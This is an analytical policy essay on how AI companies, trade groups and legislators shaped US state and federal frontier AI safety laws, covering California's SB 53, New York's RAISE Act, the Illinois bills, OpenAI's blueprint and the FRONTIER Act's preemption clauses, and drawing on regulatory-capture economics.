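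SB 53 also gives the state information that Anthropic's outline did not call for, such as incident reports. But it may reach fewer companies, because it does not cover them on the basis of R&D and capital spending, as the outline would have. A well-funded laboratory with few customers could have fallen under Anthropic's version while escaping SB 53's main duties. Anthropic itself endorsed a law that bound it more tightly than its own outline would have.

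### Early objections to New York's RAISE Act

Anthropic was less supportive of New York's bill. After the legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark objected on social media that key definitions were unclear and that a developer might not get a chance to correct a deficient safety plan before the state enforced the law. He thought the broad definition of a safety incident, combined with a 72-hour reporting deadline, would produce needless reports and distract companies from serious problems. He also warned that multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations posed "a real risk to smaller companies".

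Clark wanted state bills to cover only transparency, and ideally wanted a single national rule. His position was close to OpenAI's that summer, although he did not ask for an exemption.

Alex Bores, who wrote the bill in the State Assembly, called parts of Clark's criticism misleading. The act covered only companies that spent more than $100 million on computing for a model's final training run, which excluded almost every small firm. Courts typically reserved maximum fines for severe violations. Financial companies already had 72 hours to report cyber incidents, and New York wanted only a short initial report. Bores also argued that a guaranteed chance to correct violations, combined with enforcement by the attorney general, would leave the law too weak to be effective.

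Bores was more convincing about small companies. Clark's complaint about the incident definition is harder to dismiss, since a regulator can miss an important warning among hundreds of trivial ones. But the bill's sponsors wanted reports before anyone was hurt, and a narrower definition might have excluded them. The San Francisco Public Press gives the example of stolen model weights. New York's original bill required developers to report any such theft, while a late amendment to SB 53 limited the duty to thefts that caused death or injury.

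Anthropic later supported New York's law, according to WIRED. Hochul signed it in December only after its sponsors agreed to rewrite it, largely with California's text. In 2026 Anthropic also accepted terms in Illinois that Clark had criticised in New York. Moore (2026) reported in *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* that the company supported SB 315, which has a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

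### The Illinois bill that went further than SB 53

Before SB 315, Anthropic backed a stricter Illinois bill, SB 3261. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed it on 3 February 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3261*, 2026), one day before a colleague introduced the OpenAI-backed SB 3444.

Much of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, as SB 3261 would have been called, mirrored SB 53. It used the same computing threshold and the same deadlines for incident reports. It even repeated California's finding that the major developers had already adopted published frameworks voluntarily. But it added several duties for large frontier developers:

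- Their safety plans had to be good enough to prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk if the company carried them out. SB 53 sets no such minimum.
- They could not use or deploy a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk.
- Every year, an outside auditor had to check whether the developer had followed its plan, whether the plan was clear enough to judge and whether the company's redactions were reasonable. The attorney general could read the full audit, but the developer did not have to publish it.
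- They had to report stolen model weights even if nobody had been hurt.

The attorney general could also have updated the definitions of covered models and companies, as Anthropic had wanted in California. SB 1047 had included both the release ban and the audits, and Anthropic was prepared to accept them in Illinois seventeen months after Newsom vetoed that bill.

The bill also covered children's use of chatbots. Providers with at least $25 million in revenue and a chatbot with a million monthly users would have needed a child safety plan and would have had to report deaths and injuries to minors. The introduced text let the attorney general seek up to $50,000 from a provider for each violation of the act, but gave families no new right to sue. It did not go as far as Munis, who wrote that developers would be liable if a model caused a minor's death or injury.

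SB 3261 also allowed deemed compliance, under conditions like those SB 53 sets for incident reporting. The attorney general could have let a developer follow an equally protective federal rule or state law in place of a particular Illinois duty. If Illinois had accepted SB 53 for the duty to publish a framework, a company could have reused its Californian document there, but it would still have needed an auditor because SB 53 has no audit requirement. This was a much better way to reduce duplicate paperwork than the one in Lehane's letter, since it would have spared companies repeated work without excusing them from new duties.

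The bill failed in negotiations. Moore said Edly-Allen switched her support to SB 315 in May because of "recommendations and red lines" raised in the talks, but did not identify whose red lines they were. SB 315 kept yearly audits but not the child protection plans. Anthropic supported SB 315, but it also backed a House bill that kept the plans. The result fits CSIS's finding that, across the states, the most demanding bills failed and more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

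### The ratchet approach

Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's state and local policy, explained the strategy to WIRED in July 2026. He called the transparency bills of 2025 "a really important start" but said policy had to keep pace with the models' capabilities. He said "transparency and self reporting are no longer sufficient safety measures" for the most powerful systems.

A company can report honestly on its own models and still be wrong. Suppose its test fails to detect that a model can help with a cyberattack, and the company publishes the result accurately and follows its framework. A third-party audit of its compliance might find nothing wrong, whereas an independent evaluation of the model could reveal the danger. This is the argument for going beyond audits, as the Massachusetts bill would by requiring independent evaluators.

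Tokmakov (2026), in *The State AI Law War*, calls Anthropic's strategy "the ratchet" because each state can go beyond the duties imposed by the one before. Tokmakov contrasts this with OpenAI's reverse federalism, under which states copy one another. Both strategies can lead to support for the same bill, and both companies supported SB 315. In Massachusetts, however, Anthropic backed a bill's AI provisions and OpenAI opposed them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

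Tokmakov counts New York as an early step in the ratchet. This overstates New York's role, because the final RAISE Act took most of its text from California and dropped a ban on releasing potentially unsafe models. The first clear increase in duties came in Illinois. He also observes that companies tend to adopt the standard of the strictest state they cannot avoid and apply it everywhere. This weakens the objection that added duties necessarily create a patchwork. An audit required by Illinois does not put a developer in breach of California law, and a report sent within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline. Differences in definitions and paperwork can still cause extra work.

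State laws also affect what Congress can pass. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that backed SB 53 and SB 315, told Transformer that safety advocates "have a stronger hand to play when stronger laws are on the books". Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* explains that the higher states set their standards, the less advocates will give up for a federal law. In June 2026, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*).

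Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that governments should be able to block dangerous deployments, but Fernandez told WIRED that this should be a federal power, though he described the question as an evolving conversation. This is in tension with Anthropic's support for SB 3261, which prohibited dangerous deployments under state law. The positions are compatible if Anthropic objects only to states stopping a release in advance, because SB 3261 set up no approval process and relied on civil penalties of up to $1 million. However, a penalty of that size is a weak substitute for the power to block a release when the company has billions in revenue.

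### Sacks's accusation and Anthropic's reply

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means a company or industry bends regulation to its own advantage. The accusation implies that Anthropic was using fear of AI to win rules that it could easily meet and its competitors could not.

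Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei replied a week later that SB 53 exempted smaller companies and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so "damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us". He said Anthropic still preferred a national standard and had supported SB 53 because Congress was moving too slowly.

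Amodei has a much stronger case than Sacks on SB 53. The law's main duties fall on a handful of companies, most of which already had safety frameworks, so Anthropic gained little advantage over its large rivals. Sacks's claim about a "frenzy" is also hard to believe, because OpenAI had counted about 1,000 AI bills in the states that year and Amodei was defending Anthropic's support for one of them.

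Fernandez told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up reaching $500 million in revenue, but his interviewer, Maxwell Zeff, wrote in the article that a few promising competitors might do so soon, and named Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral. Anthropic's July 2025 outline might have covered such companies earlier, because of their spending. Zeff suggested a more defensible argument, that any company able to build a dangerous model should face the same rules, whatever its age. Under this argument, the rules will burden some newcomers, but the risk justifies that burden.

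Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, when Anthropic was asking for more regulation. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports that Amodei wrote a post answering another critic, the investor Gavin Baker, in which he said Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. In the argument that followed, Sacks warned that a regulatory agency would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". That warning has some force against a federal power to block releases, depending on how quickly the agency works, but it does not apply to SB 53, which does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

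### The complaint that Anthropic asks for too little

AI safety advocates made almost the opposite criticism in October 2026, after Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) recounts that the draft would have required independent evaluations of models and preempted some state laws. The government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that the draft read like "Anthropic's business interests winning out over its purported safety concerns" and could forestall stronger regulation.

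This criticism is more damaging to the ratchet than Sacks's. Independent evaluation would go beyond what SB 53 requires, but preemption could stop states from adding duties in the areas the federal law covered. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company would eventually like to see in law. Mowshowitz objected that even offering such a draft as a starting point was "a very bad sign", because it indicated what Anthropic would settle for. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company said it would revise the bill.

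## The case for one federal law in place of state laws

Nearly every company and trade group in this debate prefers one federal law to many state laws. They disagree widely about what that law should require, and some asked Congress to override state laws before anyone had written a replacement.

The general case for a federal law is strong. A developer releases the same model in every state, and a catastrophe caused by that model would not stop at a state border. Federal agencies hold the classified knowledge needed for some tests. Congressman Scott Peters, who backs the main House bill, promised "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards, instead of a fifty-state patchwork" in a statement published by the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte.

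None of this shows that a federal law must replace state laws. The Clean Air Act, for example, sets federal limits on pollution from factories and power plants but generally lets states set stricter ones. Anyone who wants Congress to override state laws therefore needs a further argument, and its strength depends on what Congress would replace those laws with.

### What trade groups, investors, Google and Meta want

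The Consumer Technology Association and NetChoice, two trade groups whose members include large technology companies, took one of the strongest positions against state AI laws. In 2025, both supported a ten-year moratorium on these laws that included no federal safety duties for frontier developers. House Republicans had put the moratorium into a budget bill, and the Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were also urging the Senate to pass it. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) calls the vote a clear rejection.

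Google had already asked the White House in March 2025 to support federal preemption of state laws affecting frontier models, which it considered a federal responsibility. TechNet, another trade group, also wants a national standard that overrides state AI laws. The Chamber of Progress opposed California's SB 53. Meta publicly called that law a positive step when Newsom signed it, though it has also complained about inconsistent state rules.

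The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wants a federal law with lighter duties than SB 53. In a roadmap published in December 2025, it proposed that Congress set the rules for how companies develop models and leave the states to police harmful uses. Developers would disclose basic facts about their models under a national transparency standard. The firm's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, had said that SB 53 took some account of start-ups, but he objected to the precedent of states taking the lead in regulating a national market. The firm's lawyers have also argued that some state AI laws may violate the Constitution's Commerce Clause by burdening other states out of proportion to the laws' local benefits.

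OpenAI asks for considerably more regulation than any of these groups. If Congress adopted OpenAI's plan, a large developer would exchange its duties under California's SB 53 for a federal framework, a yearly audit and a government test of its most capable models. Andreessen Horowitz's plan would require a much shorter disclosure, and the 2025 moratorium would have added no new requirements. All three would give companies a single national rule, so a company's support for "one federal standard" is weak evidence of how much regulation it will accept.

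### Pressure on the states without a statute

The campaign continued after the Senate vote. By November 2025, House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025). On 11 December, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

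The White House followed in March 2026 with a legislative framework that sought a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement arguing that federal rules could implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes these moves and the response of Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center. Butler argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to preempt state law.

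He is right about the president. The president can order federal lawyers to sue a state, but a court has to decide whether the state's law remains in force. The commission's theory is harder to dismiss in principle, because valid federal regulations can override conflicting state laws, but a policy statement is a weak basis for overriding them.

Pressure on states may still work without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026 with a milder law based on notices, before any judge had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, since Colorado had already postponed the original act. But legislators in other states could reasonably conclude that passing an ambitious law will lead to a federal lawsuit.

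### OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026

OpenAI published its plan for Congress on 2 June 2026, when Illinois's legislature had passed SB 315 but the governor had not yet signed it. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) applies reverse federalism, the company's idea that states should settle on matching laws for Congress to adopt. It lists seven elements that a federal law should contain at a minimum:

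1. **Risk evaluations and protections.** Companies test for severe risks, such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and explain why any remaining risk is under control.
2. **Transparency.** They publish safety frameworks and reports, with redactions for security and trade secrets.
3. **Audits.** Large developers hire an independent third party every year to check compliance.
4. **Incident reports.** They report critical safety incidents involving deployed models, including unauthorised access to sensitive model weights.
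5. **Security for model weights.** They protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders.
6. **Whistleblower protection.** Employees can report serious concerns without retaliation.
7. **Accountability.** Breaches have enforceable consequences, and the law gives no "blanket safe harbors" from liability.

OpenAI presents these elements as an emerging consensus among California, New York and Illinois. That description fits published frameworks and incident reports, but only Illinois requires audits. Some of the list also goes beyond what the three states' texts have in common. SB 53, for instance, requires a developer to describe how it secures its model weights but sets no minimum security standard. The last element is notable because two months earlier OpenAI had been supporting the Illinois bill with the liability shield.

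OpenAI also wants Congress to require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI has enough staff and expertise. No state requires this, and such testing is now voluntary. CAISI would examine what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, and could recommend further protections. It could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its response to them.

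Such a recommendation has some force. If CAISI found that a model gave real help with a nerve agent and the company released it anyway, the company would have to say so publicly, and investors, customers and courts could use that admission. But the disclosure would come too late if someone copied the weights or built a weapon in the first week. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a federal testing regime that could block or reverse dangerous releases.

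The evaluation would also have a deadline. If CAISI missed it for lack of people or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. Companies have a legitimate concern that the agency could delay their products for months, and the deadline protects them from that. But it would also let Congress weaken the test by underfunding the agency. CAISI's budget was $15 million in June 2026, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). If three companies submitted models in the same month and CAISI could test only one in time, the other two companies could release theirs untested.

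In return, OpenAI asks Congress to "preempt state laws that seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks". States would remain free to act in areas such as youth protection, electricity and AI education. In the blueprint, OpenAI calls the state requirements a foundation for federal law and "not its endpoint", but under preemption only Congress and federal agencies could add to them.

### The risk of a gap between state and federal rules

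Two weeks later, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed the blueprint clause by clause in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Khan (2026) objects mainly to the order in which the blueprint's parts could take effect. Congress can end a state law the day a statute comes into force, but it cannot create evaluation methods, trained auditors or a working test for loss of control that quickly. If preemption came first, SB 53 and its penalties would be gone before the federal system could function.

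Suppose a federal act overrides state frontier laws in March and gives the Commerce Department until September to write the rules for incident reports. In June, a model helps an intruder break into a hospital network. California's reporting duty no longer applies, and the federal one has no form, deadline or recipient yet. The developer may report the incident anyway, but nobody can penalise it if it doesn't.

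OpenAI can answer Khan's objection by pointing to its blueprint, which calls for preemption "with this comprehensive federal framework in place". That answer holds if "in place" means operating, but if it means only enacted, state duties could end before federal ones begin. The blueprint does not define the phrase, and its phased plan for CAISI suggests that parts of the framework would take years. A statute could easily prevent the gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty takes effect. Some parts of the framework could start sooner than others. Khan considers the transparency requirements the most ready to build, because company frameworks, SB 53 and the EU Code already provide templates.

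Khan's second complaint is that the blueprint does not define "the same frontier safety risks", the phrase that would determine which state laws the federal law would replace. For example, a state law that requires chatbot providers to report deaths among their users might count as frontier safety or as ordinary consumer protection. Khan expects years of litigation if Congress does not settle such questions in the text of the law. Several of OpenAI's other proposals depend on the term "severe risk", which is also undefined. Khan compares the problem to a 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years later, the government still had not settled the definition of a reportable incident.

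These objections apply to almost any federal framework, including one written by OpenAI's critics. They are most serious for a plan that removes existing state laws, because a slow or vague federal regime does much less damage if those laws stay in force.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Two days after OpenAI's blueprint, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It resembled the blueprint in many ways. Under the draft, large frontier developers would publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks, report safety incidents, undergo third-party audits and face civil penalties. CAISI would become a permanent body with an authorised budget of $100 million a year.

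In other respects the draft was tougher. Each large developer would have to hire a private verification organisation, licensed by CAISI, to judge whether the developer's framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Auditors under Illinois law check whether the company follows its framework and the law. The Secretary of Commerce could set minimum quality standards, which SB 53 lacks. State attorneys general would share enforcement with the federal government, so a lenient federal administration could not leave the law entirely unenforced.

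The preemption clause was broader than OpenAI's but would have lasted for less time. Section 121 would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, as eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reported. That covered subjects well outside catastrophic risk. As examples, Trahan's office named a California law that makes developers post summaries of their training data, and the part of another that requires large providers to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video. The draft would have replaced the watermarking mandate with voluntary federal standards.

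Readers disagreed about what the clause would do to the three state frontier laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could preempt all of them. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override them. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" them, with state attorneys general enforcing the federal version. The disagreement is understandable because the draft preserved state laws on activities at or after a model's deployment, and SB 53 regulates both those activities and earlier ones. A duty to report on a newly released model looks like a rule about deployment, while a duty to assess risks from a model used only inside the company looks more like a rule about development.

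The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". A ceiling would prevent states from setting stricter rules than the federal ones. Haworth added that the draft traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws for nothing. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called the draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating".

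Haworth was right that the draft set a ceiling, at least for laws on model development during the three years, but the rest of the complaint went too far. The draft expressly preserved general civil rights, labour and privacy laws and product liability claims, and its frontier duties were stricter than California's.

Another argument for federal legislation has little to do with the patchwork of state laws. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, described a case in which the federal government, apparently caught by surprise, improvised a heavy-handed response against an AI company. The government relied on powers that were not designed for frontier AI and gave the company no due process. Congress could tell federal officials when to intervene, which states cannot do, while leaving SB 53 intact.

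### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act and "floor preemption"

Obernolte and Trahan revised the draft and introduced it on 23 July 2026 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The bill addresses LawAI's concern. According to a section-by-section summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), federal officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify the order. Violating the section could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. OpenAI's blueprint gave CAISI no power to stop a release.

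The sponsors also narrowed the preemption clause. According to Broadband Breakfast, the clause would stop states from giving AI developers new duties on risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, interprets this as a ban on new state laws. On that reading, SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would all survive.

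This largely avoids the gap that worried Khan, because the old laws would stay in force while federal officials wrote the new rules. Federal delay would still matter, because states could not respond to a new danger with new duties in the three areas until the federal rules were issued, however late that was. The LessWrong post points out that the bill gives most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whose office it creates in a single line of its definitions. That official would have 180 days to produce all the required rules.

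The clause would also lock in existing differences between state laws. Illinois could keep its audit requirement because it acted in time, but Massachusetts, Trahan's own state, could not pass a similar one later. Massachusetts has a pending bill that would require independent evaluators to examine models, and a court might have to decide whether that counts as third-party auditing.

In November Trahan changed course. A new section-by-section document dated 19 November calls for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal bill would stand and weaker ones would give way. The four versions would have very different effects on a state that wanted to go further:

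| Proposal | Illinois's existing audit law | A stricter state law passed later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Congress would override it | Congress would block it |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Readers disagreed | Blocked for three years if it regulated model development |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | It would appear to survive | Blocked in the three named areas |
| Trahan's floor preemption, November 2026 | It would survive if more protective than the federal law | It would survive if more protective than the federal law |

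None of these proposals is law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no later action in September. Representative Suhas Subramanyam had pushed for a committee session that month to amend and vote on the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

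At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still being rewritten to protect stronger state rules. The bill expires with the current Congress in early January unless both chambers pass it first, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) notes that Democrats will then control both the House and the Senate. That improves the prospects for a federal floor, a minimum standard that states can exceed. President Trump could still veto such a law, and he has spent a year trying to remove state AI laws.

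### How state laws already make room for a federal standard

Congress can spare companies duplicate work without preempting the states. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois each include a clause that lets a designated federal standard satisfy state requirements. These federal-equivalence clauses are a form of deemed compliance, but the state decides whether the federal standard is good enough.

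California's clause covers only incident reporting. The federal standard can be a law, a regulation or even a guidance document, and it does not have to require developers to send reports to California. A developer that declares that it intends to use this route could therefore report incidents only to the federal government.

Illinois can accept a federal standard in place of its own only if the federal standard includes audits comparable to those Illinois requires. If Congress copied SB 53 into federal law, with published frameworks and incident reports but no audits, and did not address preemption, Illinois could not accept that law as equivalent, and developers would still have to hire an auditor every year. If Congress included a comparable audit, Illinois could accept the federal law, and a developer could satisfy both governments with one audit.

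The condition therefore prevents a weaker federal law from becoming a ceiling by default. It also gives companies a reason to want audits in the federal law, since they will have to pay for an audit in Illinois anyway. OpenAI's blueprint fits this incentive well because it includes yearly audits and common standards for "interoperable audits across jurisdictions".

But Illinois cannot bind Congress. If the same audit-free federal law expressly preempted state rules on frontier safety, it would override SB 315, including its equivalence clause, and the audits would end. The content of the federal law and the wording of its preemption clause therefore have to be judged together. Even a federal law with strong duties can later prevent states from requiring enough if models grow more dangerous and Congress does not update it. With an equivalence clause, a state can respond by withdrawing its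 approval, as California's officials must if the federal standard falls behind.

Equivalence clauses weaken the argument that only preemption can remove duplication, but they do not address the companies' concern about future laws. An equivalence clause covers the duties a state imposes today and does not stop another state from creating a new one next year. Preemption would prevent that and help companies plan years ahead, but the public would lose the states' ability to react before Congress does.

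Trahan's floor would leave that ability intact, but someone would have to decide which state laws are "more protective". For example, a state might require incident reports within 72 hours but no audits, while the federal law allows 15 days but requires a yearly audit. If the laws were compared as a whole, the state law might look weaker and be preempted. Comparing them duty by duty would preserve the state's shorter deadline alongside the federal audit. This second method follows the logic of the Illinois condition, which requires an audit in return for an audit. It would protect the states better but leave companies with more of the differences they want Congress to remove.

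## The critics' case that alignment entrenches rules companies already meet

Critics argue that alignment can limit the states even if Congress never overrides a state law, because each legislature that copies an existing law makes it harder for the next one to pass something stricter. If the copied law mostly requires what large developers already do, the country ends up with a standard that requires them to change little.

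The argument has four steps:

1. Developers write their own safety policies and choose the thresholds and protections in them.
2. A state makes developers publish and follow such policies but sets no minimum for their content, as California did in SB 53.
3. Companies ask other states to match that law.
4. When a legislator proposes stricter duties, companies or their allies object that the bill would create a patchwork.

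Each of these steps is fairly ordinary on its own. Legislators often start from good industry practice, and companies have reason to complain about conflicting rules. The last two steps cause trouble in combination, because every state that copies the text adds another law that a stricter bill could conflict with. The companies' objection then gets stronger whether or not the copied rules are any good.

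In December 2025, the super PAC Leading the Future ran an advertisement accusing New York's RAISE Act of "creating a chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", as Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*. California's SB 53 was then the only frontier safety law any state had enacted. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that copying SB 53 would turn a law meant as a floor into a ceiling.

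### Weak rules, favoured companies and rules that are hard to change

Critics often conflate three complaints that each need their own evidence: that the rules are weak, that they favour established companies, and that they become harder to change.

The complaint that state AI rules are too weak is in tension with the complaint that they favour large companies. A rule requiring every frontier developer to keep its model weights in a secure facility costing $200 million would be strict and would favour the richest companies. A one-page yearly disclosure would be a weak requirement, but any newcomer could easily file it. David Sacks's charge against Anthropic depends on state rules being burdensome, while many safety advocates complain that the same rules are too light. A rule can be both costly and useless, but anyone who makes both complaints has to show where the cost comes from.

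Entrenching a rule does the most harm when the rule is weak, though even a good rule can go out of date as models improve. Politico said the laws OpenAI favours would "lock in a stable legal framework" with relatively little regulatory force. The laws could be both weak and lasting even if they did nothing to hurt OpenAI's competitors.

### Regulatory capture and raising rivals' costs

The complaints rest on two ideas from economics. The older one comes from George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Economists now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article.

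Stigler reasoned that an industry can use the government's power to coerce, which no company has, to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, suppress substitute products or fix prices. He expected politically powerful industries to prefer barriers to entry over cash subsidies, because new companies would enter and share the subsidies. His example was the American system of oil import quotas, which cost consumers about $5 billion in higher prices. A $2.5 billion subsidy would have been equally attractive to the industry, but existing refiners would have had to share it with every new refinery.

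Stigler also tested the theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Farmers who owned trucks wanted high limits, while railways wanted low ones, especially where they carried freight over short distances and trucks could compete with them. He found that limits were higher where railway hauls were longer, where farms had more trucks and where roads were better. These three factors explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks.

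Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, described a narrower strategy in which a dominant company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure raises its rivals' costs sufficiently more. The rivals then produce less, so the dominant company can charge more or sell more. One of their examples was a mandatory product standard, which could shut out rivals at almost no cost to a company that already met it. They also noted that government regulations can raise rivals' compliance costs relative to the dominant company's.

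Their condition for such a strategy to pay can be written as:

ΔMC / ΔAC > 1 + ε / [(1 − σ) × εₛ]

Here ΔMC is the rise in the rivals' marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit), ΔAC is the rise in the dominant company's average cost, and σ is the dominant company's market share. The terms ε and εₛ measure how strongly buyers and rival producers respond to price. If the dominant company has 60% of the market, ε is 1 and εₛ is 2, the right-hand side is 2.25. A rule that adds $1 to the company's average cost is then profitable for the company only if it adds more than $2.25 to its rivals' marginal cost.

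If the law exempts a rival, it doesn't raise that rival's marginal cost, and the strategy fails. SB 53 exempts smaller developers from its main duties, so in that respect it raises costs for the largest companies but not for their small competitors. The theory could still apply to a large rival that has to build a compliance programme from scratch, or to a company about to cross the revenue threshold. Writing a safety framework is also mostly a fixed cost, so it adds little to the cost of producing each additional chatbot answer. But Salop and Scheffman observed that a large enough rise in average costs can drive small companies out of the market or discourage new ones from entering.

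Stigler's theory of regulatory capture fits a law with a small-firm exemption better, because he expected small firms to get concessions. He thought they had more influence in the political process than in the market. Under the oil import quotas, for example, the smallest refineries received import rights equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8%. An exemption for start-ups therefore doesn't rule out capture, since large developers could still benefit if a mild law prevented a harsher one.

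But Stigler emphasised a different benefit. He predicted that industries would seek to control entry, and SB 53 contains no licence or quota. Critics who say that large developers have captured frontier AI law are therefore relying on his general thesis without his main prediction.

The economist Sam Peltzman later offered a less absolute version, which *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises. Peltzman accepts that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still hurt competition. For instance, proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and established companies can afford it more easily than small innovators. Lawmakers exempt small developers to avoid this problem, but a small company with a dangerous model then escapes some of the rules.

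### The privacy laws that OpenAI took as its model

Lehane told Politico that he modelled reverse federalism on the technology industry's campaign for state privacy laws. Critics could cite that campaign against him, since many privacy advocates regard those laws as gifts to the industry.

California passed the first comprehensive state privacy law in 2018, despite Amazon's opposition. In an internal update that year, Amazon said it preferred no regulation but would try to "narrow any new requirements to the greatest extent possible" if regulation became inevitable, according to Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections* (2021). Lehane started from a similar position on California and New York, but he also asked for new duties.

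The industry's preferred text dates from 2019, when lobbyists in Washington state won broad exemptions and narrower consumer rights in a legislator's bill based on Europe's privacy law. A senior policy director at Microsoft annotated the final draft and crossed out sections he disliked, according to *Laboratories of Capture*, a report by Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland for the campaign group Issue One. The bill failed, but Virginia took up its framework two years later.

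The evidence that Amazon wrote Virginia's bill is strong. Reuters concluded this after reviewing hundreds of internal company documents, and Zeng and colleagues name the contract lobbyist who drafted the text for its sponsor, Senator Dave Marsden. Amazon's political donations in Virginia rose from $27,750 in 2016 to $277,500 in 2020. At a committee hearing, Marsden presented an expert from the Future of Privacy Forum as neutral. He said the group had some corporate funding, but didn't mention that Amazon was one of its funders and had referred him to the group.

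Amazon said that Reuters' story had a flawed premise and relied on early, incomplete drafts. It also said it opposed "poorly crafted" state bills partly because it preferred a national law to a patchwork of state laws. When Reuters asked which federal privacy bills it had supported, Amazon did not name one.

Marsden gave a more innocent account, saying that the bill drew heavily on Washington's and that consensus was wide because the need was so pressing, Government Technology reported in *Virginia Data Protection Proposal Will Land on Governor's Desk*. Both accounts can be true, since lobbyists had already shaped the Washington text. Virginia's two chambers each passed a version by large bipartisan majorities on 5 February 2021, 16 days after the bill was introduced, according to Inside Privacy's *Virginia Legislature Passes Comprehensive Privacy Law, the Virginia Consumer Data Protection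 Act*.

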